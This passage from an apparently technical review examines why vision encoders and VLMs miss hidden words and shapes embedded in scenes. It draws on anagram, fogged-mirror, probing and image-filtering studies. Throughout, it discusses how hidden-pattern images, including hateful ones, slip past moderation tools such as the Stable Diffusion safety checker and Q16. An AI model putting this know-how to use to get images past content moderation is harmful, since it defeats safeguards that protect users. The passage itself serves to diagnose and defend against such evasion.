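| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | images with captions | 77.78 | 56 |
| EVA-CLIP G/14 | images with captions | 77.78 | 56 |
| DINOv2-B/14 | images alone | 61.11 | 44 |
| ViT-B/16 | object labels | 23.61 | 17 |
| ResNet-50 | object labels | 16.67 | 12 |
| BagNets | object labels | 1.4 to 5.5 | 1 to 4 |

A pair counts as correct only if the network gets both pictures right, so the scores are lower than the networks' accuracy on individual pictures. If errors on the two pictures were independent, SigLIP's score of 78% would mean that it recognised about 88% of the animals, and ResNet-50's score would mean that it recognised about 41%.

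The most accurate networks scored close to people, who saw each picture for three quarters of a second and chose from nine icons. Doshi and colleagues plotted the scores for people and for the original CLIP models on a chart without giving the numbers, so the table has no figure for ViT-L/14, the encoder behind the Stable Diffusion safety checker. SigLIP's and EVA-CLIP's results show that some CLIP-style encoders do well on the test, but others may not.

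The researchers tested CLIP and EVA-CLIP with classifiers tuned on ImageNet labels, and that tuning may explain some of their success. They tested SigLIP by comparing the image embedding with embeddings of the category names, which is similar to how the safety checker uses CLIP. SigLIP is therefore the clearest evidence that caption training can produce an encoder sensitive to arrangement.

### Checking for a shortcut at the seams

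A network might solve the anagrams without using the animal's overall shape. Moving the tiles creates new combinations along their edges, and a bit of contour that crosses a seam may be enough to identify a wolf. The researchers also cropped the pictures from 256 pixels wide to 224 before testing. This trims the outer tiles, so the two inputs in a pair do not contain exactly the same pixels, which may give the network another cue.

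BagNets can test whether such shortcuts are enough to solve the task. They are convolutional networks whose units respond to regions at most 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, depending on the version, while each tile is 64 pixels wide. A BagNet can use details along a seam but cannot relate distant parts of the animal. The three versions solved between one and four of the 72 pairs, so seams and trimmed edges offer little help on their own.

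BagNets also show why high accuracy on photographs is poor evidence of sensitivity to arrangement. The 33-pixel version correctly classifies 61% of ImageNet's test pictures, with 1,000 possible classes. Many photographs contain a small region that is enough to identify the object, so a network trained on them can often classify them without learning how the parts fit together.

With only 72 pairs, chance could affect the ranking of similar networks. Doshi and colleagues repeated the test with 1,440 pairs, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.99.

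### What raises the score

SigLIP ViT-B/16 and the ViT-B/16 trained on object labels are both base-size transformers with 16-pixel patches, and they classify similar shares of ImageNet pictures correctly (75.0% for SigLIP and 76.4% for the other model). But SigLIP solved more than three times as many anagrams. Patches of that size therefore don't prevent a model from recognising configural shape, and most of the difference probably comes from training.

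Doshi and colleagues suggest that training works best when it makes an encoder connect local views with the whole. DINOv2 learns to produce the same output for a small crop as a second network produces for a larger one. Caption training may have a similar effect, because the encoder often receives only a crop while the caption describes the whole picture. This explanation is plausible but untested. SigLIP also learned from far more images than ImageNet contains, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of captions from the effect of more images.

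Training methods that raise shape bias had little effect on the Configural Shape Score. One such method, stylised training, repaints pictures in many styles so that texture no longer predicts the object. It greatly increased shape bias in AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, but led to little or no gain on anagrams. Maps of the regions that influenced the ResNet-50 trained this way still highlighted small fragments rather than the whole object.

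The earlier finding that adversarial training doesn't help comes from the same test. The anagram score stayed about the same across ten versions of ResNet-50 trained with perturbation limits from zero to a Euclidean distance of 5. Keeping only the most active units in each layer, another method for increasing shape bias, didn't help either.

Across all 86 networks, shape bias and the anagram score had a correlation of 0.64, so differences in shape bias account for about 41% of the variation in the anagram score. The anagram score predicted other abilities better than shape bias did. Its correlation with robustness to noise was 0.81, compared with 0.62 for shape bias. Its correlation with the tendency to classify by the object instead of its background was 0.76, compared with 0.32 for shape bias.

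The way a transformer represents position may also matter. ViT-B/16 scored 23.6% with its standard absolute position embeddings, 51.4% with rotary embeddings, and 52.8% with both. Rotary embeddings make attention between two patches depend on the distance and direction between them. The improvement is due to the position embeddings only if the models were otherwise trained in the same way.

These variants learned from object labels, so label training does not rule out sensitivity to arrangement. A later summary in *When Models See Wholes* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2026) states that transformers trained on labels "fail" at holistic shape. "Fail" is too strong, because one such network solves half the pairs and even the standard version's 23.6% is far above chance.

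### Where the parts come together

Self-attention can link any two patches, but a transformer might rarely use the links between distant ones. Doshi and colleagues tested this by blocking some links in DINOv2-B/14, which has a 16 by 16 grid of patches. In one condition, each patch could exchange information only with patches within one or two steps, counted horizontally and vertically. A limit of two steps leaves 13 of the 256 patches, including the patch itself. In the opposite condition, each patch could use only the patches beyond the limit.

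The researchers applied the restriction to one layer at a time and measured how much the anagram score and the class token, the vector that summarises the picture, changed. Limiting each patch's attention to its neighbours did the most damage in the middle layers and much less near the beginning and end. Limiting attention to distant patches made little or no difference. A label-trained ViT-B/16, which scores poorly on anagrams, was less affected by losing attention between distant patches.

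The class token could still attend to every patch in both conditions. If it alone combined the animal's parts, restricting what the patches could attend to would have done little harm. The patches must therefore exchange information over long distances before the class token summarises them. A smear of black paint could belong to an elephant's trunk or a wolf's leg, and its vector can reflect which one only after incorporating information from its surroundings.

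Blocking long links in a single layer may have little effect if neighbouring layers can compensate, so the researchers also blocked them in every layer before a given point, or every layer after it, in four sizes of DINOv2. The class token changed most sharply as the blocked range expanded to include the middle layers, which confirmed the earlier result.

These masking experiments used DINOv2, but Doshi and colleagues found a similar change in EVA-CLIP G/14 using a different analysis. They compared the network's internal vectors for three kinds of picture pair: the same tiles forming different animals, different tiles forming the same animal, and different tiles forming different animals. In the early layers, pictures with the same tiles had the most similar vectors. Just after the midpoint, showing the same animal began to make the vectors more similar, and in the final layers sharing tiles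 had no effect on similarity. In ResNet-50, shared tiles affected similarity more than a shared animal did, right through the last layer.

*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) separates information about a patch's position from information about its content. DINOv2 preserves the geometry of the positions in its intermediate layers while steadily updating each patch's content with information from other parts of the object. *When Models See Wholes* describes the same combination in high-scoring networks generally.

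### Why an encoder can solve anagrams and miss a hidden word

SigLIP and EVA-CLIP recognise most of the animals in the anagrams, where local detail is not enough to identify them, so some CLIP-style encoders register more than local detail. Results on the object-formed words in CamHarmTI already suggested this. But an encoder that succeeds on anagrams may still miss a hidden message, because the two tasks differ in several ways.

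An anagram shows one animal on a plain background. A tile of black paint has little meaning by itself, so the encoder has nothing else to recognise. In a street scene with a hidden letter, the same region can belong to a coat at one scale and to the letter at another. Both readings are correct, and an encoder that can recognise a street or a letter when each appears alone may still represent mainly the street when they are combined.

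The anagrams also test arrangement at about the scale of the letters in a hidden word. Each tile is a quarter of the picture's width, about as wide as one letter of OBEY when the word fills the frame. Many tiles of that width cut from the OBEY picture would contain large pieces of a letter. An encoder that solves anagrams can combine regions of this size when their contents are clear. To read the hidden word, it must also assemble each letter from the sleeves, hair and shadows inside those regions.

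Another difference is the number of possible answers. In the anagram test, the correct animal only has to score higher than eight others. In moderation, a picture might contain any word or symbol, or none. A weak trace of the right shape can be enough to score highest among nine options but far too weak to trigger a warning.

Tangrams suggest that open-ended shapes can be much harder. Each is made from the same seven flat pieces, so, as with the anagrams, arrangement determines what the figure looks like. *TRACE* (2026) tested whether CLIP could match people's descriptions with the right silhouette out of 1,013. ViT-B/32 ranked the right one first in 1.09% of trials and ViT-L/14 in 1.68%. Chance is about 0.1%, so both models extracted a little information from the shapes.

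The task partly explains the low scores, since many descriptions probably fit several silhouettes. CLIP also tended to do worse on the figures that people found harder to name, but for ViT-L/14 this accounted for only about 7% of the variation between figures.

A test with whole scenes is closer to the problem of a hidden message. *Frozen Scenes, Shifting Winners* (2026) tested CLIP ViT-L/14, with 336-pixel input, as a way to score generated 3D scenes. Twenty people compared intact scenes with versions whose layout had been scrambled, and detected the scrambling 82.3% of the time. CLIP scored the intact scene higher in 16 of 25 pairs, a result that random guessing would match or beat about 11% of the time.

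Moving the camera in ways people considered unimportant changed CLIP's score at least as much as scrambling the scene did. The median difference was 1.73 points for camera changes and 1.38 for scrambled scenes. An encoder can therefore be sensitive to how an animal's parts are arranged while the score computed from its output hardly responds to how a scene is arranged. The estimate is rough because it comes from only 25 pairs, and it concerns CLIP's score, which may omit layout information that the embedding still contains.

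## Is the hidden message lost in the encoder or present and unused?

CLIP's score for a scene may not reflect all the information in its embedding, and the same could be true of hidden messages. When a moderation model misses one, its encoder may have discarded it, or the encoder may have kept it and the classifier or language model failed to use it. The verdict is the same either way, so researchers have to examine the encoder's output to tell which happened.

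### What each explanation predicts

Let *m* be the hidden message, *z* the encoder's output for the picture and *y* the verdict. If the system encodes the picture only once, the later parts learn about the picture only through *z*, so

$$I(y;m)\le I(z;m).$$

Here *I* is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If the encoder has lost the message, the right-hand side is near zero and no later part of the system can recover it. If the message is present but unused, only the left-hand side is near zero.

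A linear probe trained on the encoder's output for hidden-pattern images should do no better than guessing if the encoder loses the message. If the message is present but unused, the probe should succeed on images that the full model gets wrong.

There is also an intermediate case, in which the encoder represents a hidden shape differently from the same shape on a plain background. A probe trained on shapes on plain backgrounds would then fail on hidden ones, even though a probe trained on hidden shapes would succeed. Moderation classifiers could fail in the same way, because developers usually train them on pictures in which the harmful content is plainly visible.

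### The argument from captions

The main theoretical argument that the encoder loses the hidden message is based on how CLIP learns. Its first premise is that captions name the surface scene. Qu and colleagues point out that most captions describe the most salient things in a picture, which is plausible for ordinary photographs. Someone posting the OBEY picture might well mention the hidden word, but CLIP's training data mostly predates such images.

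The second premise is that the training loss rewards only information that helps match pictures with captions. Picking the right caption from a batch of 32,768 takes log₂ 32,768 = 15 bits of information. If the scene already provides those bits, encoding the hidden word as well hardly lowers the loss. Even if the caption mentioned OBEY, the encoder would learn little about the word unless the batch contained other, similar street scenes.

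From these premises it follows that the scene should dominate the embedding, but not that the message should vanish from it. The loss doesn't directly penalise an encoder for keeping extra information. Suppose that an embedding is roughly

$$z = s + \varepsilon\,u_m + n,$$

where *s* depends on the scene, $u_m$ on the message and *n* on everything else, and ε is small. The similarity between two embeddings then depends almost entirely on their scenes. A probe could still recover the message if $u_m$ points in a direction in which *s* and *n* vary little.

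*VLMs Need Words* (2026) found a gap of this kind between what models represent and what they use. VLMs did much better with shapes that have names than with shapes that don't, although probes found enough information about both in the models' internal features. Teaching the models arbitrary names for the unnamed shapes closed much of the gap. A lack of names can't explain why models miss OBEY, though, since they can read the same word in black on white but would first have to recognize the coats as letters.

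### What CLIP's embeddings show

Qu and colleagues tested whether the scene dominates in CLIP ViT-L/14. They embedded their hateful images and plotted the embeddings with t-SNE, which places similar vectors close together on a flat map. Images with the same scene clustered together, whatever message they contained. The embeddings were also closer to text describing the scene than to the text of the message.

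They then made relevancy maps, which estimate how strongly each image patch is linked to a given text. In a picture of a collapsed building, the maps for "truck" and "red bricks" highlighted the right places, but the maps for the hidden symbol did not.

These results support the claim that the scene dominates, but they are weak evidence that the message is lost. A t-SNE map compresses 768 dimensions into two and mainly preserves which embeddings are neighbours, so a small, consistent difference between messages could exist in the embedding without showing on the map. The pictures were also likely to match the scene texts closely, because the image generator used those texts as prompts. A useful comparison would be the CLIP similarity between the message text and a plain picture of the message.

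Relevancy maps are hard to interpret when the encoder doesn't recognise what the text describes. In *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025) used a similar technique on the same CLIP model. When they asked for a green square in a picture that had none, the map highlighted a red square and a green circle. A map that highlights the wrong area therefore shows that CLIP failed to match the text to the pattern, but it doesn't show which information about the pattern CLIP kept.

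A probe addresses the question more directly. The one Qu and colleagues trained on the frozen encoder classified 62.2% of images correctly, compared with about 50% for guessing, so the embedding seems to contain a faint but readable trace of the message.

### Rare examples and fixed attention

Qu and colleagues also suggest that one reason CLIP misses hidden patterns is that such images are rare in its training data, mostly real photographs collected before 2021. Rarity surely contributes, since encoders improve when trained on these images. But SigLIP and EVA-CLIP recognise most visual anagrams, which must also be rare in their training data, so an encoder can learn from ordinary pictures to use the arrangement of parts.

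The other suggested cause is that CLIP's attention is "static". Its self-attention weights change from picture to picture, but they don't depend on what the user wants to know, so CLIP produces the same embedding of a picture whether the question is about the weather or a hidden word. People can squint or step back when a question calls for it.

Models struggle with tasks that require looking at a picture again. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) set 85 problems, such as counting faces or connected regions, that people solve by scanning a picture step by step. GPT-5.5 solved nine and Claude Fable 5 solved three, while three people averaged 96.1%. However, these tasks require carefully tracking small parts, which is different from stepping back to see a whole word.

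The one-second test by Tu and colleagues is more relevant. People who had little time to adjust their view still did far better than the models on realistic scenes, so a fixed view explains only part of the gap.

### Shapes in a fogged mirror

*Semantic Apertures* (November 2026) tests several of these explanations together. Vadaei and colleagues made pictures of fogged mirrors in which someone seems to have wiped an opening in the shape of an object, such as a guitar. Part of an unrelated scene, such as a kitchen, shows through the opening, so the outline suggests something different from the colours and textures inside it.

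The shapes come from 600 photographs, six in each of 100 categories. Vadaei and colleagues combined each shape with two mirrors, four scenes and three versions of the opening, which kept different amounts of the object's internal structure. This gave 14,400 composites. They ran eight frozen encoders on the composites, the original photographs and the isolated shapes, and counted how often the correct label ranked first out of 1,000. The table gives the percentages.

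| Encoder | Training | Photograph | Isolated shape | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP2 B/16 | images with captions | 91.0 | 65.1 | 23.1 |
| DINOv2 B/14 | images alone | 92.8 | 55.4 | 6.1 |
| CLIP B/16 | images with captions | 80.7 | 40.8 | 5.9 |
| ConvNeXt-B | object labels | 93.2 | 41.2 | 2.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | object labels | 89.7 | 31.8 | 2.0 |
| ResNet-50 | object labels | 91.0 | 32.2 | 1.6 |
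| ResNet-50, stylised training | object labels | 76.0 | 21.3 | 0.7 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | object labels | 81.3 | 12.4 | 0.2 |

The ranking doesn't fit well with the argument that encoders miss such shapes mainly because they learn from captions. If that were so, DINOv2, which learned without captions, should have kept far more than CLIP. It did no better on the composites, and SigLIP2, which learned from captions, was the best encoder by a wide margin. The encoders also differ in their training data and in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of captions, but it does show that an encoder trained on captions can score much higher than CLIP.

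### Where recognition fails

Vadaei and colleagues built one composite for each photograph in stages to find out which step caused the fall. The next table shows the percentage of correct answers at each stage for the three best encoders.

| Stage | SigLIP2 | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape alone, centred | 66.5 | 57.0 | 41.2 |
| Shape moved to its place in the mirror | 62.8 | 54.2 | 41.2 |
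| Heavy fog, with plain grey behind the opening | 24.8 | 15.0 | 6.7 |
| Heavy fog, with a scene behind the opening | 31.0 | 15.5 | 9.7 |
| Complete picture, including the mirror's surroundings | 21.7 | 6.5 | 5.5 |

Moving the shape made little difference. Most of the drop in scores came with the heavy fog, before any competing scene appeared. Putting a scene behind the opening didn't lower the scores further, perhaps because it made the opening stand out from the fog. The fog may also have affected the scores in ways other than lowering contrast.

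A separate test varied what was behind the opening while keeping the fog the same. CLIP recognised 5.8% of the shapes when the opening showed a photograph and 5.3% when it showed a scrambled version that had similar brightness and contrast but no recognisable objects. When the opening showed a flat tone, CLIP recognised 16.2%. SigLIP2 and DINOv2 also gained about ten points from the flat tone and nothing from the scrambling.

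For these three encoders, visual clutter inside the shape did more harm than the meaning of the scene. The argument from captions implies the opposite, since a caption could mention a kitchen but is unlikely to describe scrambling. The estimates are imprecise, and for CLIP the true effect of scrambling could be anywhere from a loss of four points to a gain of three. The scene here only shows through the opening, whereas in a hidden-pattern image the scene's own objects form the shape, so their meaning might matter more.

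Vadaei and colleagues also checked whether the encoders responded to the shape at all. They scrambled the opening without changing its area, then compared how each encoder ranked the 1,000 labels with the correct and scrambled openings. The correct opening moved the right label up by an average of 242 places in CLIP and 223 in DINOv2, but rarely to first place. CLIP ranked the right label first for 5.5% of the correct openings and none of the scrambled ones.

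These rankings fit a weak signal better than a complete loss. CLIP's score also depends heavily on the list of possible answers. When Vadaei and colleagues restricted the labels to the benchmark's 100 categories, its score on the composites rose from 5.9% to 17.8% with the same encoder and pictures.

### What probes recover

The ranking test used each encoder's standard way of assigning labels. Vadaei and colleagues then trained linear probes on the frozen output of seven encoders, leaving out SigLIP2. They kept all pictures made from the same photograph together, so no probe was tested on an object it had trained on. With 100 categories, guessing would score 1%. The table gives percentages for five of the encoders.

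| Encoder | Trained and tested on shapes | Trained on shapes, tested on composites | Standard labels, tested on composites | Trained and tested on composites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 B/14 | 83.2 | 12.2 | 15.0 | 36.4 |
| CLIP B/16 | 66.8 | 11.2 | 17.8 | 25.0 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 78.2 | 11.3 | 12.0 | 25.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 65.7 | 7.1 | 7.6 | 16.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 65.2 | 4.1 | 7.8 | 11.9 |

Probes trained on isolated shapes transferred poorly to the composites, identifying between 1.33% and 12.21% of them across the seven encoders. These low scores alone don't show that the encoders lost the message, because part of the failure is the intermediate case described above. The fog and the mirror shift all the embeddings in a common direction, which causes errors in a probe trained on plain shapes. Correcting for the average shift, without changing the probe, doubled its score on DINOv2 from 12.2%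 to 24.6% and raised its score on CLIP from 11.2% to 17.0%.

Probes trained on composites did even better, reaching 36.35% on DINOv2. The encoder's output therefore contained category information that the standard labels and the shape-trained probe didn't use.

CLIP's row gives a rough estimate of how much each explanation contributes. The best probe in the table scores about 7 points higher than the standard labels, and this gap measures the information that was present but unused. The score on isolated shapes is another 42 points higher, and no linear readout in this experiment recovered that difference. For DINOv2 the two gaps are about 21 and 47 points. Some of the information missing in the second gap may still be present in a form that a linear probe can't separate, or that 400 training photographs are too few to reveal. It may also survive in the patch vectors, since CLIP's probe used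 only the final embedding. But the larger part of the problem seems to lie in the encoder.

Vadaei and colleagues didn't test that probe with altered openings, so some of its 36.35% score may not come from the geometry of the shape. They did test a second DINOv2 classifier this way and found that it depended on the opening. It scored 25.0% with the correct openings and between 0.5% and 1.3% with scrambled ones. When they swapped in an opening from another category, it predicted the new category 53.2% of the time and never the original one.

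Even that result is flawed, because openings taken from a different photograph in the same category scored 42.7%, well above the picture's own opening. Some of the substitutes came from photographs in the training set, so the classifier had probably memorised them. In a small test with 32 photographs, where the mirrors and scenes were also new, accuracy with the correct openings was 12.5% (95% interval 3% to 25%). Scrambling also altered edges and local contrast, which the classifier could have been using.

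### How 2026 models compare with people

Vadaei and colleagues also showed 500 of the composites to people and to two recent VLMs, and offered ten possible answers for each picture. On the 498 pictures with complete results, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna identified 51.6% of the shapes, people 69.9% and Google's gemini-3.8-flash 79.3%. Both models did better when they saw the shape alone, with gpt-6-luna identifying 79.6% and gemini-3.8-flash 92.4%.

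A current VLM can thus beat people at recognising a shape filled with unrelated content. Older models scored near zero on hidden words, but the tasks are too different to show how much of the gap is progress. The current models had to name an object from ten options, whereas a moderation model has to notice, without a list, that a picture contains a word at all. The fogged mirror also draws attention to the opening, while nothing in a street scene suggests that it contains a message.

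The human figure is approximate as well. It comes from 51 sets of answers, with 3 to 11 judgements per picture. All the judgements were correct for 188 of the 500 pictures, but none were correct for 31, so some shapes may have been too obscure for anyone to recognise.

Seven of the frozen encoders scored between 3.8% and 30.2% on the same 500 pictures with the same ten options. Gemini's much higher score means it has a better encoder, a language model that uses the encoder's output better, or both. Nobody outside Google can attach a probe to Gemini's encoder, so the test can't distinguish between these explanations.

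### When the language model is at fault

For ordinary visual tasks, there is good evidence that VLMs fail to use information their encoders capture. Another paper called *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared open VLMs with direct readouts of their own encoders on six tasks, including judging depth and finding the point in one picture that corresponds to a marked point in another. The encoders did well, while the VLMs often performed close to chance.

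To find the point of failure, Fu and colleagues probed the visual information at every layer of the language model. It was about as accurate there as in the encoder, so it hadn't degraded on the way. Adding trained vectors to the prompt helped only a little. According to the project's website, they also fine-tuned the encoder, the connecting layer and the language model separately, and tuning the language model helped most. Before fine-tuning, the models' multiple-choice answers partly resembled those they gave without an image.

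*Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) used probes to check whether a VLM that gave a wrong answer had still represented the relevant object and its correct attribute, such as colour or material. It estimates that both were present in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's, or at least 77.5% and 61.0% after allowing for imperfect probes.

Not every study finds that the information survives to the end of the language model. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) reports that on tasks that involve outlining objects, visual information builds up through the first two thirds of the model and then drops steeply, which still places the fault after the encoder.

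These percentages concern depth, colour and similar properties, which encoders represent well, so they do not apply to hidden messages. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a comparable fine-tuning experiment on hidden text and got the opposite result. Their position paper, *Reasoning After Perception Means Reasoning Without Vision*, includes 150 pictures in which detailed scenes form text at a larger scale. None of the fifteen models they tested read any of the text on the first attempt. They then trained different parts of Qwen2.5-VL 7B, with the following results in per cent.

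| Part trained | Correct on one attempt | Correct at least once in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Language model only | 0 | 2.7 |
| Connecting layer only | 0 | 5.3 |
| Encoder only | 86.7 | 94.7 |
| Whole model | 90.0 | 94.7 |

Training the language model taught it almost nothing about reading the words. If the encoder had already supplied them in a usable form, the language model should have learned to read at least some of them. This result is stronger evidence that the encoder loses the words than the success of encoder training is by itself, though a different training method or more examples might have helped the language model.

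Gao and colleagues explain the failure with a bound on how far the usable visual information $\tilde z$ falls short of the ideal $z^*$ for the task:

$$\lVert z^*-\tilde z\rVert \le \varepsilon_{\text{enc}}+\varepsilon_{\text{proj}}.$$

The first term is the encoder's own error. The second is the information lost when the connecting layer converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can process. The theory emphasizes the second term, but the experiment suggests that the first matters more. If poor conversion were the main problem, retraining the connecting layer should have helped more than it did.

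Language models can sometimes compensate for a weak encoder. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (Takishita, Gala and colleagues, 2025) restricted self-attention in three VLMs built on CLIP, so that the patch vectors carried less information about their surroundings. The language model largely recovered the lost performance by combining the patches itself. In principle, it could assemble a hidden letter the same way, from the brightness and position of many patches, if the patch vectors kept the relevant differences. The results of Gao and colleagues suggest that Qwen's vectors either lost these differences or held them in a form that was hard to learn from.

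Other remedies for unused information also assume that the evidence is in one part of the image. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2026) raised the accuracy of several VLM families, without training, by masking everything except the image regions that the deeper layers attended to. This makes sense for a small detail, such as a number on a sign, but masking most of the picture would destroy a word that fills it.

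### Asking the model to look differently

If an encoder's output contains both the scene and the message, a prompt might get the language model to report the message. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) tested a simpler version of this idea with cue-conflict pictures, which combine one object's shape with another object's texture.

LLaVA-1.5 13B had a shape bias 4.2 points higher than its CLIP encoder's, and Emu2-Chat's was 9.5 points lower than its encoder's, so the encoders' output must contain information about both shape and texture. The language models then relied almost entirely on one of them. In LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the shape and the texture were the two most likely answers in only 17.7% of cases. A VLM could likewise answer "street" and suppress a word present in its encoder's output.

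Gavrikov and colleagues moved one model's shape bias between 49% and 72% by changing how the prompt asked for shape or texture, with little effect on accuracy. Steering the model towards texture was easier than steering it towards shape, and prompts that asked for shape often had about the same effect as neutral ones. A larger language model was no easier to steer.

Steering was weakest between coarse structure and fine detail, the distinction closest to hidden messages. On pictures that combined the coarse structure of one object with the fine detail of another, the best prompts found by automated search raised the share of coarse answers from 34.5% to 38.6% in one model and from 52.4% to 54.5% in another. Prompts shifted the balance by only a few percentage points even when both cues were available, which helps explain why telling a VLM to look for hidden text does so little.

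### Whether more reasoning helps

Newer VLMs can reason at length before answering, which helps with many problems but adds no information about the picture. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) tests whether leading models can answer elementary questions consistently across repeated attempts and closely related variants. Models from several developers fail some tasks that people find easy.

Other tests from late 2026 give some idea of the causes. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* sorted 8,573 failed attempts by cause and attributed 53% to perception and only 5% to abstract reasoning. The most common single mistake was missing a decisive visual cue. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), the eight models tested before GPT-6 Astra was added all failed the same 461 of 2,876 basic perception questions in all three runs. When models from different developers fail on the same pictures, a weakness shared by their encoders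 is a plausible cause, though the models may also share gaps in their training data.

None of these benchmarks tests for hidden messages, and their term "perception" covers every step from the pixels to the model's description of the picture, so the errors could arise in the encoder or in the language model's use of the encoder's output. Either way, a model that starts from the description "people on a wet street" can reason about it at length without finding the word OBEY.

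### What this means for choosing a fix

A better language model can help a moderation system only if the encoder has kept the pattern. This fits the earlier comparison of model sizes, in which larger language models read more of the words made of separate objects but no more of the words formed by a whole scene. The Stable Diffusion safety checker and Q16 have no language model to improve, and they use the final embedding, where the trace of the message seems faint.

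An operator with access to the encoder can check whether it preserves the hidden message before paying for a larger model. The operator trains one probe on the final embedding and another on the patch vectors, using hidden-pattern images, then tests both on scenes and messages absent from the training set. If only the patch-vector probe succeeds, a classifier that uses the patch vectors may be enough. If both probes stay near chance, the operator should first change the encoder or the picture it receives.

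## Changing the image before the encoder sees it

Changing the picture is usually easier than changing the encoder. An operator can blur or shrink a copy before the model receives it, which needs no training and works even with commercial models whose encoders outsiders can't modify. Some published methods of this kind have near-perfect scores, but the scores tend to fall when other researchers repeat the tests. Few of the tests include pictures without hidden harmful content.

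### Why blurring and shrinking help

A Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. The standard deviation σ, in pixels, sets how far the average reaches. In a picture *W* pixels wide, the blur multiplies the strength of a wave with *f* cycles per image by

$$g(f)=e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2f^2/W^2}.$$

In a 512-pixel picture, after a Gaussian blur with σ = 8 pixels, a wave with 40 cycles per image, such as the texture of brickwork, keeps less than 0.1% of its strength. A wave with 4 cycles, about the frequency of the bars in a letter E that takes up most of the picture, keeps 93%. The bars of an E in a four-letter word have about 10 cycles and keep 62%. If σ doubles to 16, the large letter's bars keep 73%, but the smaller letter's bars keep only 15%.

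Tests on FreqBlind, whose pictures are 512 pixels wide, fit this calculation. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL 7B read 59.8% of the hidden strings after a blur with σ = 8 and 39.2% with σ = 16. Its score on the outlines of objects, which are larger and need less detail, hardly changed (34.8% and 34.3%).

Shrinking also removes fine detail, because a picture 40 pixels wide can carry at most 20 cycles. It can help further by making a large letter cover fewer patches, but only if the software doesn't enlarge the picture again. A standard CLIP model would stretch the 40-pixel copy back to 224 pixels, so the letter would cover as many patches as before and shrinking would only blur the picture.

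### One filter for every picture

*Illusory VQA* (Rostamkhani, Ansari et al., 2024) applied the same filter to every picture. The filter blurs the picture twice, smooths it further by replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, converts it to greyscale and sharpens the result. Depending on the set, the hidden object is a handwritten digit, an item of clothing or an animal. Each set has ten possible objects, plus "no illusion" for pictures that hide nothing. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after filtering.

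| Viewer | Digits | Clothes | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.5 → 68.0 | 16.7 → 48.7 | 34.9 → 84.0 |
| BLIP-2 | 15.7 → 40.2 | 11.7 → 45.2 | 32.6 → 93.7 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 15.3 → 21.2 | 13.9 → 44.8 | 42.6 → 85.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 9.0 → 9.0 | 9.0 → 13.7 | 13.9 → 51.2 |
| People, unfiltered | 96.7 | 74.6 | 93.0 |

The filter helped most with animals, which have distinctive outlines. It did not help LLaVA on digits, where the scores match those of a model that always gives the same answer. BLIP-2 outperformed people on animals by 0.7 points, a result the paper emphasises. But the human score comes from three annotators who each saw about 110 pictures, and 0.7 points is less than one picture in a sample of that size.

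Strings of characters remained hard to read, even with the filter. On pictures hiding three to five characters, the filter reduced GPT-4o's word error rate only from 90.3% to 76.4%, while people had an error rate of 31.9% without it. Filtering also made a version of CLIP that Rostamkhani and colleagues had fine-tuned on hidden-pattern images less accurate. The model recognised 94.4% of the animals in unfiltered pictures but 88.7% in filtered ones.

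### Near-perfect scores from shrinking

*SemVink* (Li, Cai and Wang, 2025) reported much larger gains from a simpler change. It tested eleven VLMs on HC-Bench, a new set of 112 pictures, half hiding text in Latin or other scripts and half hiding objects. When asked directly what was hidden, the models identified between 0% and 5.36% of the text or objects. Even when a follow-up question named the hidden content, no model exceeded 10.71%.

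Once the pictures were shrunk to between 32 and 128 pixels, every model scored at least 91% on both text and objects. The paper's headline figure of over 99% applies to the best five models, including o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 100%. The average across all eleven models was about 98%.

Li, Cai and Wang also tried to imitate squinting by lowering the brightness and raising the contrast of the full-size picture. None of the five models they tested could read the hidden text this way. This fits the explanation based on fine detail, since changing the brightness of a whole picture leaves its texture in place. But they tried it on only one picture, which hid the words "New York", and they used the same picture to choose the range of sizes.

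Later tests of shrinking produced far lower scores. Chen and Soydaner shrank the same 112 pictures to 64 pixels and gave them to Qwen2-VL 2B, whose score fell from 17.0% on the originals to 2.7%. They suggest that such a small picture leaves too little information for a small model.

Model size can't explain all the differences, though. Qwen2-VL 7B scored 100% on text and 96.4% on objects in the *SemVink* test. When Liu and colleagues gave 84 of the pictures to Qwen2.5-VL 7B, a newer model of the same size, it recognized at most 57.1% of the text and 30.4% of the objects at any of the five image sizes they tried.

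Scoring probably accounts for much of the gap. In the *SemVink* test, human graders accepted a general category, such as "face" for a particular person, while Liu and colleagues used an automatic rule that required the target's name. It's also unclear whether the *SemVink* scores for shrunken pictures include answers given after a follow-up question that named the hidden content.

The scores for the unaltered pictures also differ between the two papers. The 2-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL identified 28.6% of the hidden objects in Chen and Soydaner's test, while the 72-billion-parameter version identified 1.8% in the *SemVink* test. A model 36 times smaller is unlikely to be so much better at this task, so the papers' scores probably shouldn't be compared directly. Shrinking the pictures clearly helps many models, but the near-perfect scores depend on the model and how its answers are marked.

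### Blurring and stretching the contrast

Qu and colleagues looked for a transformation that would help moderation models flag hidden hate. They tried hiding detail (for example, by blurring or shrinking the image), changing contrast, and emphasising edges. A Gaussian blur followed by histogram equalisation worked best.

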